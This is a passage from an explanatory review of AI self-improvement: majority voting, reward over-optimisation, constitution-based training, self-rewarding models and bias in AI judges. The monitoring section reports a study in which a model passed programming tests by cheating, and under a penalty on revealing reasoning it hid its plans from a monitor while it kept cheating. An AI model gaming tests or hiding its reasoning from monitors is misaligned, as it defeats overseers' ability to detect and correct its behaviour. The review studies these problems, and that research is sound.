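Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. Its labels were no better than chance. A pretrained model doesn't associate the sun with the quality of a poem, so making its labels more coherent could not uncover this preference.

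In practice, the greater danger may be that the model finds a coherent set of labels for the wrong thing. For example, it might consistently label political claims by party instead of by truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which some other feature was more noticeable than truth, in which true and false claims were not equally common, or in which some questions had no definite answer the model could give. None of the techniques they tested worked reliably on any of these problems, and combining techniques helped only partly.

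*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends such methods on theoretical grounds, treating coherence as a safeguard against fitting a few labels too closely and arguing that a pretrained model is the best available guide to which patterns of behaviour are plausible. It also counts the process as partly supervised, because the search for coherence is one stage of a longer training pipeline. That seems right, and it weakens the charge of circularity, since the method relies on what people have written about truth and harm. But a developer who cited the labels' coherence as proof of their truth would be assuming that the model had learned the right concept, and a coherent set of false labels would pass the same test.

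### Is a vote a weak check?

The obvious defence of voting is that many opinions are usually better than one. If 101 witnesses each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

Asking one model 101 times is different because the vote usually settles on whichever answer that model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, the vote is again right about 98% of the time, but if it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote is wrong about 98% of the time. The samples don't influence one another, but they all come from the same model, so the vote removes random errors but not the model's tendency toward a particular answer.

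On a single question, training on votes can only make a model more confident in the answer it already tended to give. He et al. saw this when they rewarded a model's confidence on 25 problems, training on each one separately. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its first answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that looking at one question at a time is a mistake. Training adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions, 256 in their main experiment, and applies the total to a single set of weights. They estimate that a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself, and the overall harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong votes add up.

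In an idealised example, an answer key would produce 256 adjustments of one unit each, all in the same direction, for a total of 256 units. Voting gets 64 of the questions wrong, and each mistake adds an error of one unit. These errors total 64 units if they all point the same way, but only about 8, the square root of 64, if they point in random directions, because they mostly cancel. The useful adjustment grows in proportion to the size of the batch, but the total random error grows only with its square root, so random errors hardly matter in a large batch.

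Wilson and colleagues measured the directions in five models before training. They expressed the agreement between two adjustments as a number that is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that voting and an answer key agreed almost perfectly, with values from 0.997 to 1.013. (Measurement error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

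They then deliberately corrupted the correct rewards. When they reversed about 20% of them at random, the agreement stayed at 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones, it dropped to 0.29, and at about 31% it became negative. Rewards from a separate reward model gave a value of 0.98, a small but measurable shortfall. A reward model has the same biases on every question, so its errors do not fully cancel. Any judge with a consistent bias will make errors of this kind, which is a problem for AI feedback generally.

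The defence also explains how voting can correct mistakes. Wilson and colleagues looked at 66 hard problems outside the training set on which the model's vote was wrong. After 20 steps of training on votes, the vote was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. An earlier study by He and colleagues found something similar after training on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the votes would be wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers to those problems and still improved on other tests, so better results do not show that the votes were right. Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models, which both groups used, can benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness.

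The model still improved more when trained with an answer key. After 20 steps, the accuracy of its vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 84.5% with the key, but only to 77.2% with voting. The runs were also shorter than those in which other researchers saw collapse, and errors were already accumulating slightly faster than random ones would.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse that can occur later in training to a direction of change shared by the training problems. In its experiments, removing this direction prevented collapse entirely, and adding it back caused collapse. Collapse also became more likely with more training problems. The theory was less useful for forecasting, since its predictions underestimated collapse and were right no more often than always predicting collapse would have been. Still, the mechanism fits the stock answer that Shafayat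 and colleagues saw. Giving the same answer to every question raises agreement on all of them at once, so the resulting errors reinforce one another.

Voting is a check on a model's answers as long as its errors are scattered across different answers, but the votes don't show when this stops being true. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* says that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". Developers who cite rising reward as evidence that a self-trained model has improved are therefore assuming that agreement means correctness, which is what they need to show. They have a good argument if they test the model on problems with known answers, even if every reward in training came from the model itself.

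### Judging a model by its training score

Even a carefully designed score that doesn't involve self-agreement can stop measuring quality. Reward over-optimisation occurs when training continues to raise a score while the quality it was supposed to measure gets worse.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries and then optimised new summaries against it. People liked the summaries better after a little optimisation but less after a lot, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

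Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model, which they called the gold model, stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its verdicts, optimised answers against a proxy, and then looked at what the gold model made of the result. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they simply picked the answer with the best proxy score out of many, the gain in the gold score roughly followed the formula

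gain = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. When *d* is small, the gain grows almost in proportion to it. The gain is largest when *d* reaches α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value.

The formula shows why a good track record does not guarantee that high scores will keep indicating quality. Before training, developers may have checked that answers with high scores are usually good. Training then optimizes for high scores, which can produce bad answers that nobody saw during the check. A developer who cites the final score as evidence of quality is relying on the check in a situation it did not cover. If the developer also counts an answer as good just because it scores well, the argument becomes premise-circular.

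The same thing can happen to a measure meant only for monitoring, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote down its plan in the reasoning before its answer. A second model could catch the cheating by reading that reasoning. The researchers then added a training penalty for reasoning that revealed such a plan. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning its plans but kept cheating. Anyone judging it by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. The researchers recommend against strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. The reasoning is useful evidence about a model's behaviour only while training does not reward the model for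 making it look good.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes a milder version of the problem. The researchers tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. When they trained a model on cases resembling the test, its test score improved, but its results in separate audits did not. The model had apparently learned how to behave in that sort of story. Another model learned to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. This result is better evidence because giving advice differs from facing a temptation oneself, so the model had to generalise from one to the other. How much evidence a test score provides therefore depends on what the developers trained the model on.

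### A trained model's approval of its constitution

Anthropic wrote the constitution for its Claude models with Claude as the main reader. Anthropic explains most of the rules because it wants Claude to understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it, and then uses the document in training. If someone later asks Claude whether the constitution is good, Claude will probably say yes, and people may be tempted to count this in the document's favour.

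Written out, the argument would be:

- Claude approves of the constitution.
- Claude has good judgment about values.
- So the constitution is probably good.

If someone supports the second premise by saying that Anthropic trained Claude on a good constitution, the argument is premise-circular because it assumes its conclusion. They could avoid this by, for example, comparing Claude's advice with that of people they consider wise. The argument would still be weak, because training on a worse constitution might also have led Claude to approve of it.

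A model's approval of the constitution it was trained on is weak evidence that the constitution is good, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 98% of models trained on a good constitution would approve of it, and that 95% of models trained on a flawed one would approve of theirs. Approval then raises the odds that the constitution is good by a factor of only 98/95, or about 1.03. Disapproval is more worth looking into because it lowers the odds by a factor of 2.5, since 2% of models trained on a good constitution would object, compared with 5% of those trained on a flawed one.

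Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. It still wants to know where Claude disagrees. Consistent with this, Anthropic expects some of its current thinking to look misguided later, perhaps deeply so, and it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. There would be much less need for that request if Claude's agreement were enough to show that training had worked.

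The role of earlier Claude models in drafting and commenting on the constitution is easier to defend. Anthropic warns that the document may be unclear or even contradictory in places. If a model points out that two passages conflict, people can check by reading them, regardless of how the model noticed the conflict. Likewise, the quality of a suggested sentence doesn't depend on who wrote it. But if one Claude model supplies some of the wording and a later one finds it convincing, the later model's opinion adds little to the earlier one's, because the two probably share many habits of thought.

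A model that approves of its principles may also misunderstand them. Wen and colleagues propose using their coherence method to label which of two responses better follows a constitution, but they would still want people to check that the model interprets the constitution as intended. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of harm could produce perfectly coherent labels and sincerely approve of every sentence in the constitution.

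### When a tool returns a model's opinion

Circular support is harder to notice when it passes through several pieces of software. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* discusses this problem in agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their next step and can call tools such as a database or a calculator. In the paper's main example, an agent calls a tool named "risk expert" to assess a task. The tool sends the question to a second language model, which returns the answer that the risk is high. The agent's software stores this answer the same way it would store a database record, and the agent bases its decision on the stored answer.

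The paper calls this semantic laundering because a guess is treated as an observation without any new evidence. To prevent it, the paper proposes that developers classify tools by what they can establish. Some tools observe the world, as a sensor does. Others compute something from observations, for instance by sorting them. A language model generates statements, which should not count as observations just because a tool returned them.

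The distinction is useful for training too. Developers may receive a judge's verdicts as a column of numbers from a grading service, which looks no different from the results of running a program. Counting votes is an exact computation, but if the votes are all a model's own answers, the total measures only how often the model gave each answer.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. Its rule that a model's statements are always weak evidence is also hard to accept. A thermometer, too, shows temperature only indirectly, through the height of a liquid, and people trust it because someone has compared thermometers with known temperatures. Developers can likewise compare a judge's verdicts with known answers, although this only covers the kinds of questions they tried.

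## How can a model improve by learning from its own judgments?

Majority voting pushes a model towards the answer it already tends to give, but a judge with a principle or a list of criteria can favor a different answer. Training on such verdicts can improve a model even when the model is its own judge.

Young explains why this success is puzzling. It is unclear why the model wrote harmful answers if it could already identify them, or why its verdicts should help if it could not. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, deepens the puzzle because it implies that processing a message can never add information about its source. Software cannot recover more about a scene from a blurred photograph than the photograph contains. Likewise, a model that learns only from its own outputs cannot acquire a fact that was missing from both its weights and its prompts.

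### Recognising an answer and finding one

The theorem limits how much information there is, but not how easy it is to use. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes, and the number alone determines which two. Finding them takes a search, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes only one multiplication. A person who does the search once and remembers the result has learned something useful, even though the answer was already implicit in the number.

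*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. On this view, a model contains "hidden knowledge" that it can use to recognise a good answer but not to produce one directly. Training the model on the answers it recognises as good lets it use that knowledge without a search.

To improve by learning from its own judgments, a model needs a generation-verification gap. In Shafayat and colleagues' definition, a model writes several answers to each question and a verifier picks one. The gap is positive if the picked answer is right more often than a single answer would be. The model in the railway timetable example had a positive gap on ordinary puzzles, but not on those that crossed midnight.

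Some tasks have no gap. A proposed sudoku solution is easy to check, but a model that is unsure when a minor composer was born can only check a date by trying to recall it again. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured the gap on tasks with known answers and found a gap of less than one percentage point on factual questions. Small models often had no gap on reasoning tasks. When there was a gap, it shrank to almost nothing after two or three rounds of training.

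### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any training that moves a model towards the answers it rates most highly. They call the rating a self-reward. It can be a judge's verdict, but their theorems concern the simplest kind, the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer.

A model writes one word at a time, so it can easily miss its own most probable answer. For example, it might begin a solution with "Suppose" 60% of the time and "Draw" 40% of the time. After "Suppose", it is equally likely to write either of two solutions, so each has a probability of 30%. After "Draw", it writes one solution 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. If the model always chose the most probable next word, it would begin with "Suppose" and never reach the most probable solution. Finding the most probable long answer can be extremely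 hard, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

Developers can sharpen a model by drawing many answers, keeping the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tuning on it. They can also use reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. If π(y) is the original probability of an answer *y* and r(y) is its self-reward, the ideal result is

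new probability of y ∝ π(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

When r(y) is the logarithm of π(y), this equals π(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so the probability of the solution beginning with "Draw" rises from 36% to about 42%. With β = 0.1, it rises to about 79%.

This calculation does not guarantee that the most probable answer is correct. Huang and colleagues prove that their methods produce a sharpened model under certain conditions, for example that the original model gives good answers often enough to sample them. They assume that answers with a high self-reward tend to be better, and they tested this on tasks with known answers. With seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable. This was often more accurate than choosing the most probable word at each step. On competition mathematics,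 correct answers from one small model had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Training on the selected answers also improved several models.

A reward based only on probability still rewards the model for agreeing with itself, so it has the weaknesses of voting. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses repeated rounds of training with this reward and describes the loop as entirely self-contained, since each version of the model determines the next reward.

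### Young's account of values

Checking a proof or a sum is often easier than producing it, but it is less obvious why judging harm should be easier than avoiding it. Young suggests that a model learns a good deal about human values in pretraining but uses little of it when it writes. On this account, a constitution gets the model to apply what it learned when it judges.

To make the idea precise, Young treats a model's internal representation of a prompt *x* and a response *y* as a list of numbers, h. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results gives their dot product, which measures how far h points in that direction. Young uses three directions:

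- v∗ is the direction of true value. The safety of a response is S = h·v∗ + ε, where ε stands for whatever the representation fails to capture.
- w is the direction the model follows when it writes. The logarithm of a response's probability is h·w plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
- v_c is the direction that a constitution *c* activates in the judge. The judge chooses between two responses by the usual formula for human raters, with h·v_c in place of a preference model's score.

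Young derives that training on the judge's preferences changes the model's direction from w to w + λv_c. Here λ is 1/β, so a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model allows a larger change. For small λ, average safety changes by approximately

λ(Σv_c)·v∗

where Σ describes how much the original model's responses vary in different directions. If they vary equally in every direction, safety improves exactly when v_c·v∗ is positive. Young's abstract asks for more, namely that v_c should match v∗ better than w does, but the theorem doesn't need this. A constitution that matched true value only slightly would still help slightly.

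Young's toy example, in which training raises the model's agreement with true value from 0.1 to about 0.63, has only two dimensions. True value lies along the first axis, so v∗ = (1, 0). The model's writing direction is w = (0.1, 0.995), and the constitution activates v_c = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new direction is

w + v_c = (1.05, 1.305)

Rescaled to length one, this is about (0.63, 0.78), and the first number is the new agreement with true value. If the constitution activated the same direction in a second round, the sum would be (2.00, 1.615) and the agreement would be about 0.78. Further rounds would bring the agreement closer to 0.95, the constitution's agreement with true value, but never above it. Young warns that repeated training could also change which direction the constitution activates.

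The model starts with a poor direction because most of its pretraining text has nothing to do with values. If a fraction η of the text is relevant, Young estimates the original agreement at about η. For the constitution's direction, Young assumes an agreement close to 1 because a constitution is directly about values. This assumption, which Young does not prove, is the most important step in explaining why the judge is better than the writer. The theorem therefore shows that training helps if the constitution makes the model a good enough judge. This resembles Alston's defence of perception, in which people have justified beliefs about their senses if their senses are in fact reliable.

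Some indirect evidence suggests that models represent values before safety training. Young reports no new experiments but cites Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction controlled refusals in 13 chat models and was already present in models without safety training. That makes the account plausible, but a direction that controls refusals might not be the direction of true value.

Even an ideal constitution has a limit in this model, because it can use only what the representation captures. Young measures this with ρ, defined by

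ρ² = |v∗|² / (|v∗|² + σ_ε²)

where |v∗| is the length of v∗ and σ_ε measures the variation in ε. If ρ is 0.8, the representation accounts for 64% of the variation in safety. The shortfall compared with a judge who sees true safety is at least (1 − ρ)σ_S/√π, where σ_S is the standard deviation of safety.

If σ_S is 10 points, a judge that always chose the safer of two random responses would gain about 5.6 points over choosing at random. The best possible constitution would gain 80% of that, or about 4.5 points. More verdicts from the same judge would not raise this limit, but a model with better representations might. Young infers that human feedback remains necessary for values that pretraining text hardly covers, such as norms that emerged later.

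The account also works badly for qualities like formality, which a model can have too much of, whereas more honesty may always be better. If some answers are too formal and others too casual, no single direction improves them all. A constitution can serve several values at once only if some direction improves all of them. When the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 120 degrees apart, for instance, only a 60-degree range of directions in their plane improves both.

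Young presents the two theories as complementary. Sharpening explains improvement when an answer is harder to find than to check, while Young's theory explains improvement when a question brings out knowledge that the model doesn't use in ordinary writing. Both theories require the model to be a good judge already.

### AI labels compared with human labels

The best-known direct comparison is still *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at Google trained small PaLM 2 models on preference labels from either people or a much larger PaLM 2 model, with a fine-tuned model as the baseline. People then compared the results without relying on any model's judgments.

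For summaries of Reddit posts, the evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and when evaluators compared the two models directly, they liked them about equally. In conversations about harmful subjects, they rated as harmless 88% of responses from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline. Both kinds of training produced longer answers, which can sway evaluators, but the advantage over the baseline remained after correcting for length. The human labels came from existing datasets, so the study doesn't show how well AI labels would compare with those of carefully trained experts.

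A large judge could have passed on knowledge that the small model lacked, so Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a judge of the same size. People still preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time. In a further test on helpful conversation, the judge was identical to the model at the start of training. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and training used these scores directly as the reward. Human evaluators preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. This is good evidence that a model can improve by its own judgment, because the evaluators could have preferred the original.

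The same experiments show that a judge need not be very accurate. On summaries, the large judge agreed with human labels 78.0% of the time and the small one only 62.7%. Yet replacing the large judge with the small one reduced the trained model's win rate only from 71% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Young cites the drop in agreement as evidence that larger models encode values better. The drop does suggest that larger models are better judges, but it doesn't measure how safe or good the trained models were.

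Lee and colleagues estimate that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, so the model would usually be the better choice if results were equal. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is more cautious. It notes that researchers have not established where AI labels do better, and recommends starting with AI feedback, though larger projects are likely to add human feedback later.

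### Models that reward themselves

Lee and colleagues' judge stayed the same throughout training, whereas Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change with the model. If training also improved the model's judgment, each round could provide better rewards for the next.

The researchers started with Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the judgments, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each a mark out of five. Training then taught it to prefer the answer with the highest mark to the one with the lowest. The new model repeated the process with its own marks.

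| | Before self-reward | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School arithmetic, exact answers | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions, exact answers | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model improved a great deal according to GPT-4's verdicts, but it showed no such gain on the exact tests. The small losses on those tests are not very surprising, because the training did not target arithmetic or factual recall. The growing length of the answers is more worrying, because judges often favour long answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written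 which, and found the later models better. That supports GPT-4's verdicts, but the test was small and the researchers were judging their own models.

The model's improvement as a judge only weakly supports the idea of a virtuous circle. Human-ranked examples had already raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-reward added only three more percentage points.

Later work found that the gains level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the same kind of self-reward for four rounds on a smaller Llama model, as a baseline for its own method. The model's win rate on a similar model-judged test rose from 22.6% to 27.1%, 29.8%, 34.6% and finally 35.4%, so the fourth round added less than one point. This time the answers barely grew longer.

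*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) attributes such stalling to the model's worst answers coming to resemble its best after a few rounds. The model learns from the contrast between them, so as that contrast shrinks towards zero, so does the change that training makes to the weights. The paper proposes taking the two answers from different stages of the model's training so that they remain distinct.

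*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends evaluating the final results with a different judge from the one used in training. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 as the separate judge, although two language models can share a bias toward long answers.

### How much of the benefit of correct answers can a model get by itself?

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* by using puzzles with exact solutions. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. If Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights", then Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave. A puzzle with eight people has 256 possible answers, but a solver can check any one of them by going through the statements once.

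Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote solutions to puzzles with two or three people and judged each solution several times. The researchers discarded solutions on which the verdicts were too divided, then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected. On new puzzles with two to eight people, its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%. Training with the true solutions instead of the verdicts raised it to 46.6%. A second stage with four- and five-person puzzles raised accuracy to 44.8% with the model's own verdicts and 53.3% with the true solutions. After each stage, training on the model's own verdicts had produced a little over 60% of the improvement that training with the true solutions did.

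Repeating the process on the same puzzles helped less each time. The best result after three rounds was 44.1%, but using true solutions in the third round instead gave about 53%, so the model could still learn more from those puzzles than it had from its own verdicts.

Critique and revision worked better for a larger model. When the verifier rejected a solution, the model revised it using the verifier's feedback, and the pair became training data if the verifier accepted the revision. The accuracy of a model with 12 billion parameters rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost as high as the 53.6% reached with true solutions. A model with 1 billion parameters gained nothing from revision, partly because it often changed correct solutions into wrong ones.

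Qi and colleagues also counted how many puzzles the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. Self-judged training left this number almost unchanged, although the model succeeded more often on its first attempt. The sharpening account predicts this result, since the model had become more reliable at giving answers it could already find. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports a similar plateau in other models and a slight fall in success over many attempts, which suggests that their answers had become less varied.

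The gains were much smaller when the training prompts included proofs and scientific questions without simple answers to check. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500, and its score on school arithmetic fell from 89.2% to 89.0%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not distinguish plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, but could not rule out that the prompts were less suited to the tests.

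Other studies from 2026 also suggest that a model's judgment is weaker where it would be most useful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested a large model as a judge on pairs of answers from a smaller model, where the better answer was known. The judge chose correctly 87.7% of the time on requests where it could repair the fault without help, but 72.2% of the time where it could do so only with a user's feedback. It still did much better than chance in the harder cases, so the gap between judging and generating remained but was smaller.

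*S3Gym* (2026) compared the scores that agents gave their own actions with rewards from the environment. The scores were less reliable when success depended on an opponent's strategy or on something the agent could not see. Even accurate scores did not reliably lead to improvement by the next test, because an agent also has to work out what to do differently.

### Learning to check proofs

In mathematics, a model can give the right final answer for the wrong reasons, and a proof may have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to train a model to find mistakes in its own proofs. At first, when asked to write a proof and then assess it, the model tended to declare the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

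Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek first had mathematicians score proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for seriously flawed. They then rewarded a model, the "verifier", for matching these scores. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while objecting to a mistake that was not there. So the mathematicians also rated the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier" to judge whether a criticism was justified.

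They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it. If the format was correct, its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of its self-assessment)

The second part depended on how close the model's own score was to the verifier's, and on whether its criticisms were justified. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0. If the model also gives it 0 and identifies the flaw, it can receive a reward of 0.24, but if it rates the proof as perfect, it receives nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1.

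As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for people to find. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any objections. Each proof received the lowest score that its confirmed objections supported, or a 1 if it had none. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with experts' judgments.

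Mathematicians graded the final contest results. With many attempts and checks, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The researchers used their own verifier to measure some other results, including improvement over successive revisions. Those results are weaker evidence because the model was trained to satisfy that verifier.

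DeepSeek's model shows that self-verification can work on difficult problems, but not that it can start without human judgments. The model was not initially better at checking proofs than at writing them, and expert scores helped it become so. Later rounds could then extend the verifier's skill to proofs that no person had scored.

### Training the judge on its own verdicts

A judge model can also learn by grading its own judgments. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model mark answers against a rubric and explain each mark. A copy of the same model then graded the explanation from 0 to 4, and this grade was the only reward. After every training step, the researchers updated the copy to match the judge.

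In an earlier version, both the judge and its copy answered "yes" or "no" to each criterion. Training made the model more likely to say "yes" in both roles. The reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy stayed at 73%. When the copy gave a grade from 0 to 4 instead, the model could less easily earn a reward by favouring one word. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 72.4% to 78.7%.

The researchers had people verify the correct verdicts for 100 prompts, and used these to monitor training but never as a reward. On the difficult criteria in this set, the judge's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 73.7% at their chosen stopping point. When they let training continue, it reached 75.9%, but the judge got worse on other tasks. Its agreement with doctors on medical answers had risen from 82.5% to 85.9%, then fell to 82.9%. The correlation between its marks and human ratings of summaries fell from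 0.441 to 0.345, lower than before training.

Accuracy on the difficult criteria would have told them to continue. They chose the stopping point with a combined score,

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

where A is the judge's accuracy and *e* is the average error in the copy's grades, as a fraction of the scale. The error counts double because training compares grades, and both grades in a comparison can be wrong. V peaked near step 130 of 200, after which the copy's grades became less accurate even as the judge continued to improve on the difficult criteria.

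Liu and colleagues then used the judge to label answers for training a 27-billion-parameter model, which they tested on graduate-level science questions with known answers. Labels from the original judge lowered the model's score from 80.9% to 79.0%, while labels from the self-trained judge raised it to 81.5%.

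## Are there specific reasons to distrust a model's judgment of its own outputs?

Under the fair-treatment principle, people may defend a method by using it only while they have no specific reason to doubt it. Researchers have tested AI judges extensively and found several such reasons. Some are weaker than commonly thought, and most concern particular kinds of judgment.

### Do judges favour their own work?

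Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other sources. Some models rate their own answers higher than other judges do, and some rate them lower. *UDA (2025)* found differences from −38% to +90% on Arena Hard, a set of test prompts.

A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface (2025)* therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments, used as a proxy for the answers' real quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

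*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in writing style by using a task without any writing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

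Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that had barely distinguished between selections, reduced the average self-preference to 0.003 points. Individual judges still differed considerably, so the near-zero average does not show that every model is free of self-preference.

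In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average and the others about 4.5, regardless of who had really made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

*Beyond Sycophancy (2026)* found that, in moral dilemmas, models adopted a position they had not originally favoured far more often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment. The effect was large in older models but much weaker in newer ones.

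These results matter most for self-critique. In the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, the assistant criticised an answer that appeared in the conversation as its own, which might have made it more lenient. Developers could reduce that risk by not saying who wrote the answer. In the reinforcement learning phase, the judge compared two answers by the same model, so a fixed bonus for the model's own work would have raised both scores equally without changing the choice.

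### Judges and their relatives

A preference for familiar text would not cancel in this way, because one of the model's answers can be more typical of the model than the other. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) found signs of such a preference in four older families of open models. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts. The answers from a judge's own family were written by a different model in that family.

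The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win. The last column can be calculated from the others because every judge's shares for the four families add up to the same total.

| Family | Its answers, by its own judge | Its answers, by the other three judges | Other families' answers, by its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.0% |
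| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |

The first two columns show how the same answers scored with different judges, so they give a better measure of bias than the first and last columns. By that measure, Qwen and Yi both gained 7.6 points from having a related model as the judge, and the average gain across the four families was 6.7 points. Comparing the first and last columns would make the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look fair, because Qwen's answers also did well with the other judges and Yi's did badly.

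However, the other judges on the panel are not an outside standard, so an analysis that takes its estimate of quality from the panel can itself be circular, as Awuni and colleagues point out. They therefore had researchers compare answers without knowing where they came from. Two researchers reached the same verdict on 266 of 400 pairs. Allowing for these human verdicts did not reduce the family effect.

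Familiarity may explain much of the preference for answers from related models. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in a related model's answer as in an unrelated model's. When the researchers controlled for this difference, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. This correlation does not prove that familiarity caused the preference. But if judges do reward text for being predictable, part of every verdict is a self-agreement reward, even when the judge is also applying a constitution.

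### Mistakes that different models share

Replacing a judge with one from another company may not solve the problem, because models from different companies may make related mistakes. As evidence, Awuni and colleagues cite one earlier study in which judges favoured models that behaved similarly to them, and another in which correlated errors made panels of judges less diverse than they appeared.

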